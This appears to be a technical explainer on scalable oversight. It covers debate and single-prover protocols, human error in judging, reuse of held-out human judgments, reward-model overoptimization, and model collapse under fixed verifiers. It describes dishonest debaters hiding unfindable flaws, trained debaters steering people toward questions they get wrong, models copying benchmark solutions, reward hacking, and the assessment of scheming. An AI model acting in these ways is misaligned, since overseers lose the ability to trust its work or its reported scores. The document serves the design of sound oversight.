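People do not always agree, so the 2023 paper also treats human answers as random. In its example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and predicts that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

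This creates a new problem, because thousands of small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion even if each one is too small to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a stability condition, which they call being K-Lipschitz:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any human answer.

The number of human answers then grows in proportion to K². It does not depend on the length of the computation, unless K does.

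Two procedures with 1,000 questions show how much K can vary. If a procedure picks one question at random and returns the human answer, K is about 1. If it approves a plan only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K is more than 600, because lowering the chance of each yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of approval from 100% to 37%. K² is then about 400,000, so it would be simpler to ask a person all 1,000 questions.

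Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million human answers to one disputed question. It has to check Alice's probability to within 1/600, and even an ordinary 95% margin of that width would take about 350,000 answers. The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so a reliable verdict requires repeated runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the number of human answers grows, but not for deciding how many to collect.

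### One prover and random checks

Debate requires that Bob can find Alice's mistakes and has a reason to report them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on this, and ask what is possible with only one model, the prover. Their answer depends on how many human answers can be wrong without changing the conclusion. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human oracle's answers change.

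For such computations, their simplest protocol works as follows.

1. The prover lists every question that the computation would put to a person, along with the answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot alter any entry later without being caught.
2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the conclusion follows from the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to people.
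4. The verifier accepts the conclusion only if every human answer matches the list.

If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the conclusion is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that all the checks pass is at most (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is below 13.6%. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human answers, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. Lowering the chance of a miss to 5% takes 300, as in the earlier table for random samples.

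The agreement arises because the human part of this protocol is a random sample. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones people will check, and the proof prevents it from drawing a conclusion that the answers do not support. The firm can get most of the fingerprint's benefit without cryptography if, before anyone draws the sample, it saves all the model's answers where the model cannot edit them.

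The guarantee holds only against a prover with realistic limits on its computing power. Chen and colleagues have another version that also works against a prover with no such limits. It needs on the order of d/ε human answers, where d is the number of rounds in which questions depend on earlier answers. Logarithmic factors and the desired level of confidence raise the number further.

Many computations are not robust. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can work for all computations that consult an oracle, as Chen and colleagues explain. If changing any one of 10,000 answers changes the conclusion, a dishonest prover needs only one false answer, and the verifier would have to check nearly all of them to find it. In cross-examination, Bob solves this by pointing to the false answer. The conclusion that a dam is safe is probably not robust, since one serious weakness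 makes a dam unsafe.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes independent errors but not shared ones. They also show that a single query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, but there is no evidence that human judgment has such a simple form.

Requiring every answer to match is also too strict for real people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that every further check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If careful reviewers disagree with a sound list on 1% of the questions, all 200 checks will match only 13% of the time. If the firm instead allowed up to five mismatches, it would reject a sound list less than 2% of the time and accept a list with a 5% mismatch rate about 6% of the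 time. But the conclusion would then have to hold even if 5% of the answers were wrong, instead of 1%.

### When Bob cannot find the mistake

A dishonest Alice can quickly write a long argument with a flaw that an equally capable, honest Bob cannot find in any reasonable time. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2023 protocol avoids it by covering only arguments that people could check in full, given enough time.

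*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases by restricting how Alice may argue. She breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then pick a subclaim to debate further, or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose a modeling assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive.

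Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Bob samples the subclaims in the best way, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. The robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is a special case in which every answer has the same weight. Under that condition, ρ is at most of order 1/ε.

A subclaim may need an argument of its own, and each further level lowers Bob's chances of catching a lie. After d levels, he catches it with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 runs give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is far less work than searching the whole tree, which has 99<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims at the bottom.

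Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor if its only information about human judgment comes from answers to questions. They measure the debaters' work, but each run also ends with a subclaim for a person to judge. No firm will have an engineer judge 3,000 subclaims to settle one claim, so models would have to predict most of the verdicts, and the firm would need fresh checks on those predictions. A shallow argument with plenty of support for each claim avoids much of this work.

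Their rule makes honesty the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. However, Alice can lose even when she is right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her claim is true, but she can't defend it with this argument. Li and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable because an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments should not fail when one of them is wrong.

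### When people give wrong answers

Theorems about debate usually treat the human answer as correct by definition, but real judges often make mistakes. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, laypeople were still wrong about 42% of the time after reading the arguments. Asking judges smaller questions does not necessarily prevent these errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

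A protocol that needs only one human answer is especially vulnerable to such mistakes. Suppose Alice is honest and has written out a million correct steps, and people would wrongly reject one step in 10,000. A dishonest Bob then has 100 steps to choose from, and he wins every time if he can predict which ones people get wrong.

One remedy is to build human error into the protocol's rules. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the protocol asks a person one of the marked questions, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

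This rule protects against false claims as long as people err on at most a fraction ε of the questions. An honest Bob can mark the questions people get wrong and supply the correct answers, so their mistakes no longer help Alice. But a dishonest Bob can also replace answers to attack a true claim, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever answers he replaces. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists, so a true claim without one loses.

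Bob's set of marked questions is too large to write down. Instead, the developers can save a frozen copy of him at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up for a person, they ask the copy whether to overrule her, then reset it so that it cannot adapt to earlier questions. They also test the copy on randomly drawn questions, which takes no human time, to make sure that it does not overrule her too often.

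The frozen copy must have a strategy for the whole debate before the debate begins, which may be beyond its ability. Real models can also mark only the questions they can recognize. If no model can tell which questions people get wrong, an honest Bob can't correct the answers. It is unclear how well the scheme would work with real models.

### Natural questions and the questions debaters ask

The limit ε means little until someone specifies which questions it covers. These could be natural questions, such as those engineers answer in their ordinary work, or the questions that trained debaters send to people. The difference can be very large, because debaters learn to win, and a debater with a weak case does best on questions that people tend to get wrong.

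Suppose people err on 1% of natural questions, and the firm chooses a protocol that tolerates a 1% error rate. If training leads the debaters to draw half of their leaf questions from that 1%, half of the leaf answers can be wrong. That is fifty times the error rate the protocol tolerates, even though people are as accurate on natural questions as before.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect a similar effect when AI systems do research. Training a system to win human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, leaving mostly those they are least likely to catch. Some will also look unlike human mistakes, so reviewers may overlook them even when they are easy to correct. Experience reviewing human work is therefore a poor guide to how well people will judge the work of these systems.

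The debates are on record, so developers can see which questions the debaters ask. The firm should therefore test its reviewers on leaf questions from recent debates rather than on typical engineering problems. It should repeat the test after each round of training, since the debaters may have learned to ask different questions.

A limit measured on natural questions would also let Bob overrule every question about one dam, because those questions make up far less than 1% of the questions that engineers answer. Alice could then prove nothing about the dam. The limit has to be measured on a set of questions narrow enough to prevent this.

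Even with the right set of questions, ε is hard to measure. To find out how often people are wrong, the firm needs correct answers to compare with theirs, and for many leaf questions nobody has any. But more effort often produces better answers, so the firm could draw 300 leaf questions from recent debates, have its usual reviewers answer them, and then give the same questions to a team of specialists with much more time. If the specialists overturn nine answers, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a margin of about two percentage points. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out any mistakes the specialists share with the reviewers.

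The firm could also choose the limit ε by raising it until Alice could no longer establish useful claims, then lowering it a little. This would show how much human error her arguments can tolerate, but not how often reviewers actually err. The protocol protects the firm only if they err less often than the limit allows.

### Judgments above the leaves

People can also judge the higher levels of a decomposition. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model summarized short sections, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer parts, until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, both for the short sections and at higher levels, where they could work from the summaries below instead of reading the book.

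"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes a model trained to summarize sections of a book and then summarize those summaries, so that people can supervise each step without spending many hours on the whole book. But if a section's summary leaves out a murder, someone who reads only the summaries cannot tell that it is missing. People who had read the books were better placed to judge the result, and the paper reports that the model matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. An operator who collects feedback at every level still needs some checks by people who have seen the original material.

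A decomposition can end in questions that people cannot answer reliably. Bowkis and colleagues discuss AI agents that do safety research on the next generation of agents. The agents' findings go into an overall assessment of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. One subquestion might be how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to the system that developers want to deploy. Experts could disagree about this even after studying the experiment closely, and a wrong judgment could invalidate the whole assessment.

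Decomposition still helps if the subquestions are easier to judge than the original question. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. Developers could investigate it by having laypeople use the protocol on tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for laypeople, then comparing the laypeople's verdicts with the specialists' answers.

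Combining correct answers can also go wrong. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Each study's stated uncertainty may still be correct, in which case a person who checks the studies one at a time will find nothing wrong. The numbers are illustrative, but this kind of overconfidence is the main reason Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current protocols can produce trustworthy safety assessments.

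Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, so combining the verdicts is easy, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can share a weakness even if no two of them are correlated. Having an agent select a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent could produce a small number of new studies that capture what the whole collection has shown. The new studies would be scored by how accurately another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could check a small collection more thoroughly, but a high score would not show that the original conclusions were right.

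For the dam report, the firm should spend some of its experts' time checking assumptions that many answers share. If the flood estimate, the spillway design and the evacuation plan all use the same rainfall record, checking that record is more useful than checking three more leaf answers drawn at random. A model can help list such assumptions. The firm should also ask an engineer who hasn't seen the model's list to write her own, because the model's list may omit an assumption that all the models make.

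## Keeping judgments from being used up by reuse

Human judgments are expensive to collect, but reusing them makes them less informative. Suppose the engineering firm has 1,000 human verdicts on answers from its dam reports. Its developers test their AI judge against them, change its instructions, and test again. They keep whichever changes raise the score, including some that help only on these 1,000 answers. The more often they do this, the less reliably the score predicts how the judge would do on other answers. Training on the verdicts usually has the same effect faster, because the system adapts to each verdict and not only to the overall score.

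### How a score can rise without any knowledge

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case, an attack on machine learning competitions in which participants submit guesses for hidden labels and receive a score. The attack requires no knowledge of the subject. A slightly stronger version works as follows.

1. Submit 100 lists, each with 1,000 random yes/no guesses, and note their scores.
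2. Keep every list that scores at least 50%. In the others, change every yes to no and every no to yes, which lifts their scores above 50%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 100 lists.

A random list's score typically differs from 50% by about 1.3 percentage points. After step 2, each list therefore has about a 51.3% chance of matching any given label. On an average question, right votes outnumber wrong ones by 2.5, while chance moves this difference up or down by about 10. For k scores and n labels, the majority's accuracy is approximately

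Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 100 scores and 1,000 labels, this is 60%. On new questions, the same procedure would be right half the time.

| Scores reported | Apparent accuracy with 1,000 labels | Apparent accuracy with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

Choosing the best of the 100 lists would give about 54%, so most of the inflation comes from combining information from many scores. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. Their method would give about 57% here, and they prove that the inflation is at least of order √(k/n). In their test with 4,000 labels, the final list scored well above 50% on those labels and about 50% on 8,000 others not used to build it. A deliberate cheat could score even higher by changing one guess at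 a time, since each change in an exact score reveals one label.

An honest developer's ordinary methods can have an effect similar to that of submitting random guesses. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes, all pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

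The analyst mistakenly used the same held-out examples to choose the attributes and then to test the result. The firm would make the same mistake if it tried 500 small changes to the judge's instructions, checked each change against the 1,000 verdicts, and combined the ones that seemed to help.

### A holdout that reveals less

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets developers request averages computed from the held-out labels, such as a judge's accuracy, without seeing the labels.

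1. The algorithm calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points with a little random noise added, it reports the training figure. The developers learn only that the two figures roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out figure with some noise, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
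4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The developers therefore learn something specific about the held-out labels only when their own figure was misleading. The noise limits how much any single label can affect the answers. With these rules, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of labels, as long as the number of misleading figures grows more slowly than the square of the number of labels. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In another experiment, where 20 attributes were weakly informative, the method still produced a good classifier.

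The firm can copy the design, but its 1,000 verdicts are far fewer labels than the formal guarantee requires. With the constants in the proof, answering 100 questions to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of ten, takes about 55 million labels. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiments used much looser settings.

The training figure in step 1 can come from any source, so the firm could use the AI judge's pass rate instead. The algorithm would then report the judge's figure whenever human verdicts roughly agreed with it. This would work well if the judge is usually accurate, but a badly biased one would soon exhaust the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that reveals even less, giving researchers only a yes or no on whether a finding holds up.

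### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many versions the developers submit. In a variant that needs no tuning, a new version must beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them.

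With ordinary reporting, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, it is at most of order

(log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>,

which hardly changes as k increases. No method can do better than order √(log k / n), even if the participants choose all their submissions in advance.

Reuse doesn't always do much harm. Blum and Hardt recalculated the results of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, scored on 3,600 labels. Ordinary reporting had led to little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people already behave much like the Ladder when they use a held-out set only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless we also know how developers used the results.

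*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the Ladder fails if a participant can open a new account for every submission. A firm would create the same problem if it gave each team its own Ladder on the same labels and let the teams share results. By the published bound, limiting the error to one percentage point would take about a million labels, although fewer may be enough. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that builds on each improvement in turn, and suggests averaging scores over random resamples of the labels to make the attack harder.

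The Ladder's biggest drawback for oversight is that it never reports a decline. Developers can use it to choose between versions of a judge, but it cannot show them that the latest version has become worse. To detect a decline, the firm needs a separate set of labels that nobody uses for selection.

### When the questions and answers leak

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect labels only while the labels remain secret. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model may memorize them, and limiting the number of reported scores will not help. As an earlier section described, some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro from the projects' own records.

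If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true accuracy of p appears as

c + (1 − c)p.

If 10% of the questions leak, a model that is 60% accurate on unseen questions scores 64%. An equally capable model that hasn't seen the leaked questions would appear four points worse.

Human judgments can leak to the system in more ways during oversight than they can from a public benchmark. Debate transcripts that record the human verdict may become training data for the next debaters. Reviewers' notes may sit in a folder that the system can search. Different questions can also share an answer. If the firm holds out a question about one dam's spillway but trains on a summary of the same spillway's capacity, the held-out question tests memory. The firm should therefore hold out all the material about a dam instead of individual questions.

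*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that run without ongoing human annotation. It notes that static benchmarks quickly become outdated and proposes automated evaluation that changes with the model. New questions would make leakage less of a problem, but if a model also writes the answers, shared errors become a problem again.

### Overoptimization of a reward model

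A reward model reuses the human judgments it learned from in every score it gives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when another model is trained against those scores. Paying people for enough judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to get high scores from the smaller ones.

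The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from the original, and equals the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If the formula still holds that far out, the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

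The decline is related to the kind of answers in the reward model's training data. If the best of those answers were usually long, the reward model may learn to reward length, which works until the language model begins to write answers longer than any in the data. Ordinary noise in the scores makes the expected improvement too large, but under the simple assumptions that Gao and colleagues examine, noise alone does not make the gold score fall.

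Training the reward models for four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement in the gold score over one pass, but a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had about the same effect as stopping early.

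These experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate their judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits some newer methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the gold score.

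### Collecting new preferences in each round

The usual remedy is iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). After some training, people compare the latest model's answers, the developers train a new reward model, and training continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, then

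gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from refreshing is βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. New comparisons repair the reward model in the region the language model has moved into, but they do not remove the effect of ordinary noise, which is part of α. Since α and β depend on the amount of data, assuming they stay constant also means assuming that people supply about as many useful comparisons in each round as in the first.

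The formula implausibly implies that, if developers can choose how far to train, the highest reachable gold score is proportional to k, so a hundred rounds could reach a score a hundred times as high as one round could. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and later experiments found a limit quite early.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, a reward model with seven billion parameters, instead of people, labeled answers to 1,000 instructions. The experiments tested three decisions that developers have to make.

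| Decision | Options | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which preferences train the new reward model? | The latest round's, all rounds', or a sample from every round | Using all of them worked much better than the alternatives |
| Which reward model guides training? | The latest, an average of all of them, or the lowest of their scores | No option removed overoptimization entirely |
| Where does the language model start each round? | The original model, the latest one, or a point in between | Returning to the original was robust but limited later progress |

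Overoptimization weakened from round to round, but a little remained after four rounds under every combination. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Models that did not return to the original often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so better judgments in the second round may not remove a bad habit learned in the first.

The first result is compatible with the idea that reuse exhausts judgments. Old comparisons cannot serve as a fresh check on a reward model that trained on them, but they can still help train a new reward model to recognize bad answers. Without them, the new model might again reward a trick that an earlier round had corrected. The experiment also favored reuse in one respect, because the simulated judge applied exactly the same standard in every round, which human raters may not do.

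Laboratories adopted repeated rounds of human feedback early. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their models with new human feedback about once a week. They did this because their reward models were unreliable among high-scoring answers, where they had little data. Each round started from the same initial model. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) also described collecting human comparisons in weekly batches, with people comparing the latest model's answers before the next round of training.

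The formula suggests basing the timing of new human judgments on the distance d. A weekly schedule is easy to organize, but a model can move a long way in one week and hardly at all in the next. Developers could set a limit on d, pause training when the model reaches it, and resume only after people have judged the new outputs.

### Retraining on model output

Another kind of reuse occurs when a model generates its own training data. The first generation learns from human data, and each later one learns from the output of the one before. Repeated retraining can make the outputs worse or less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

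Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found that when a training loop lacked enough fresh real data in each generation, the quality or diversity of the generated images declined progressively. Keeping a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the less demanding condition mentioned earlier, in which training on all the data so far, both real and synthetic, keeps the error bounded.

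Estimating an average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation produces a batch of numbers centered on the previous estimate, and every batch is the same size. If each new batch replaces the old ones, its sampling error adds fully to the earlier errors, so after k generations the variance is k times the original. If the batches accumulate, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data and adds only 1/k² of the original variance. The total can then never exceed

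1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original variance.

Accumulation prevents the sampling errors from growing without limit, but the final estimate may still be too inaccurate because the synthetic batches contain no new information about the true average. If the original data was off by two meters, the final estimate will be off by about as much. A loop can improve on its starting point only if something outside it adds information. In practice, this is often a verifier that decides which outputs to keep.

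### Convergence to a fixed verifier

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model is retrained repeatedly while the verifier stays the same. In each round, the model generates data, the verifier accepts or rejects each item, and a new model trains only on the accepted items.

Their mathematical model uses linear regression. Each output y depends on an input x through

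y = x·θ* + noise,

where θ* is the true set of coefficients. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, centered on θ<sub>c</sub>, and accepts an item if y lies close enough to x·θ<sub>c</sub>. The distance between θ* and θ<sub>c</sub> is the verifier's bias. The verifier may be a person or a model, and it gives only yes or no answers.

In the first round, even a biased verifier can help. A model trained on little real data has large random errors, and rejecting its most implausible outputs reduces them. The verifier's bias adds a new error, but the model still improves if this error is smaller than the reduction in random error.

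In the long run, only the verifier's bias matters. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the distance between the model's estimate and θ<sub>c</sub> by at least a constant factor, so the influence of the original data fades to nothing. If the number of accepted items keeps growing, the noise disappears too, and the model converges to the verifier's center. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change where the model ends up.

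Consider a one-dimensional example in which a river's daily level averages 5 meters, with a standard deviation of 1 meter. The firm's model starts with an estimate of 4 meters and generates artificial readings around it. The verifier accepts readings between 4 and 7 meters, a range centered on 5.5. The average of the accepted readings becomes the next estimate. With enough readings to make sampling noise negligible, the estimate changes as follows.

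| Round | Estimate (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.79 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 5.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 5.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 5.39 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 5.50 | 0.50 |

The estimate passes the true value on its way to the verifier's center, so the first two rounds improve it but further rounds do not. If the original estimate had been 4.8 meters, with an error of only 0.2 meters, the loop would eventually have made it worse.

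A verifier that guards against errors in only one direction is even more dangerous. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects readings that are too high but accepts any low one, the estimate falls without limit. By analogy, reviewers who penalize only overconfidence could reward more and more cautious answers until the answers contain almost no information, though the theorem itself covers only the estimation of an average.

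### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a verifier kept the 10% of each digit that it rated most realistic, and the generator trained on those.

The Fréchet inception distance measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. The best model after 40 rounds reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The score improved quickly at first and then leveled off. Without a verifier, the images became much worse.

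This experiment used more real data than the 500 images. The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000, and its accept and reject decisions passed part of their information to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or to a decline. The plateau also occurred because the original 500 images offered little variety and the verifier tended to reject the kinds of digits that were hardest for the generator to draw.

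A language model with 135 million parameters gave a similar result on news summaries. It improved for several rounds and then leveled off when a verifier compared its summaries with human-written ones, but showed no meaningful improvement over 15 rounds without the verifier. In simulations of the regression model over 60 rounds, a biased verifier led the estimate to θ<sub>c</sub>, as the theorem predicts. Real language models have no single set of true coefficients, so the theorem does not show that they must converge the same way. But the early gains and later plateau appeared in all of these settings.

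Checking too strictly can increase a model's error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that has the right answer and accepts anything within a set tolerance of it. When training updated only some of the model's coefficients, tightening the tolerance first reduced the error and then increased it, partly because fewer items passed. Some randomness in the model's outputs also helped, because when outputs vary too little, the verifier mostly accepts items that already fit the model, which leaves little to learn from. With enough randomness, a tight tolerance and updates to all the coefficients, each round reduced what remained of the initial error by a constant factor.

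For recursive oversight, adding more rounds with the same AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for new human judgments. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the reward models came closer to the simulated judge with every round, which would have happened whether or not that judge was right. The firm has to use new human judgments to correct the judge, because correcting a few of the system's answers does not move the judge's center. New verdicts from the same reviewers will also reproduce any bias those reviewers share.

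### A refresh procedure

No published rule sets how many times a firm may use a set of human judgments. The following procedure combines the results above with ordinary statistics.

1. Split the judgments before using them. Assign whole dams at random to three sets: one for training, one for choosing between versions, and a sealed one for checking the result. Divide the sealed set into several parts, so that opening one leaves the others fresh.

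2. Log every use. For each judgment, record who made it, when, and which model version produced the answer. For each set, record every score that anyone received and what they decided because of it. Also record which training runs included the items or close copies of them, and how far the system has moved since people last judged its outputs.

3. Reveal as little as possible. For choosing between versions, report only whether the new one clearly beats the old one. Keep lists of individual mistakes for the training set, because a developer who reads them in the selection set will fix those particular mistakes.

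4. Compare old and new labels. Open one part of the sealed set and test the current system on it. Suppose the judge agrees with 92% of the 1,000 old verdicts but only 87% of 300 sealed ones. The 95% margin for the difference is

   1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 300) ≈ 4.2 percentage points,

   so the five-point gap is probably real. With only 100 sealed verdicts, the margin would be almost seven points, and the same gap could easily be chance. As with any sample, the margin should be wider if many of the verdicts concern the same dam.

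5. Find out why there is a gap. The sealed verdicts date from the same time as the old ones, so a gap between those two sets suggests overfitting. The firm also needs new verdicts on the system's latest answers, and these may be harder, or the reviewers may have become stricter. To tell the difference, keep a frozen version of the judge that nobody selected or trained with the old set, and test it on both. If it scores 80% on each while the current judge drops from 92% to 87%, the old set is losing its value. If both versions drop by five points, the new items are probably harder or the standard has changed.

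6. Retire a set when its time is up. For the sealed set, this means after one use that influences a decision. For the selection set, choose a budget in advance, as Thresholdout does. By the formula for random guessers, about ten exact scores are enough to inflate the result by as much as its 95% margin of error, whatever the number of labels. Honest developers will usually do less damage than that, so a budget of ten is cautious. Retire the set immediately if its answers have leaked, or if step 4 finds a clear gap that step 5 traces to overfitting.

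7. Put retired judgments to work as training data. When training the next reward model, combine them with new comparisons of the latest outputs. Consider returning the system to its original version as well, so that it does not carry over habits from earlier rounds.

8. Check the verifier itself. In each round, have people judge a random sample of the answers it accepted and another of those it rejected. If the verifier's mistakes all lean the same way, correct it before running another round, even if the system's score is still rising.

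## Keeping human judgments independent of AI output

Sealing a set of verdicts keeps it away from the developers, but it doesn't stop AI output from influencing reviewers before they give those verdicts. That influence makes reviewers repeat the mistakes they are supposed to catch. A reviewer may paste a leaf question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The review form may show her the AI judge's verdict before she has given her own. Or she may read arguments by the system under review and come to believe them. These problems need different remedies because the firm may never find out about the chatbot, but it designs the form itself, and it cannot do without the arguments if it uses debate.

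### How copying spoils a vote

Suppose five raters each decide whether an answer is right. Each rater is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Now suppose each rater copies the same chatbot's verdict on a random 34% of the items, and that the chatbot is also wrong 20% of the time. Each rater is still wrong 20% of the time, so checking raters individually would show no decline. But on items the chatbot gets wrong, each rater errs with probability 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.2 = 47.2%, and the majority errs 44.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% on items the chatbot gets right. Overall, the majority's error rate rises to 10.4%.

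| Share of verdicts copied | Majority's error rate | Majority's error rate where the chatbot is wrong | Chatbot's error rate according to the panel | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 68% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 20.7% | 68% |
| 34% | 10.4% | 44.8% | 12.5% | 72% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 88% |

The fourth column matters most if the firm wants to know how good the chatbot is. The true error rate is 20%, but a panel that copies 34% of its verdicts would report 12.5%, and one that copies 80% would find almost no errors. As copying increases, the raters also agree with each other more often, which people usually take as a sign of quality.

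Adding raters helps very little. With 34% copying, a panel of 101 would misjudge about 29% of the chatbot's mistakes. Once the copied share exceeds 37.5%, each rater is wrong more than half the time on those items, and a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely.

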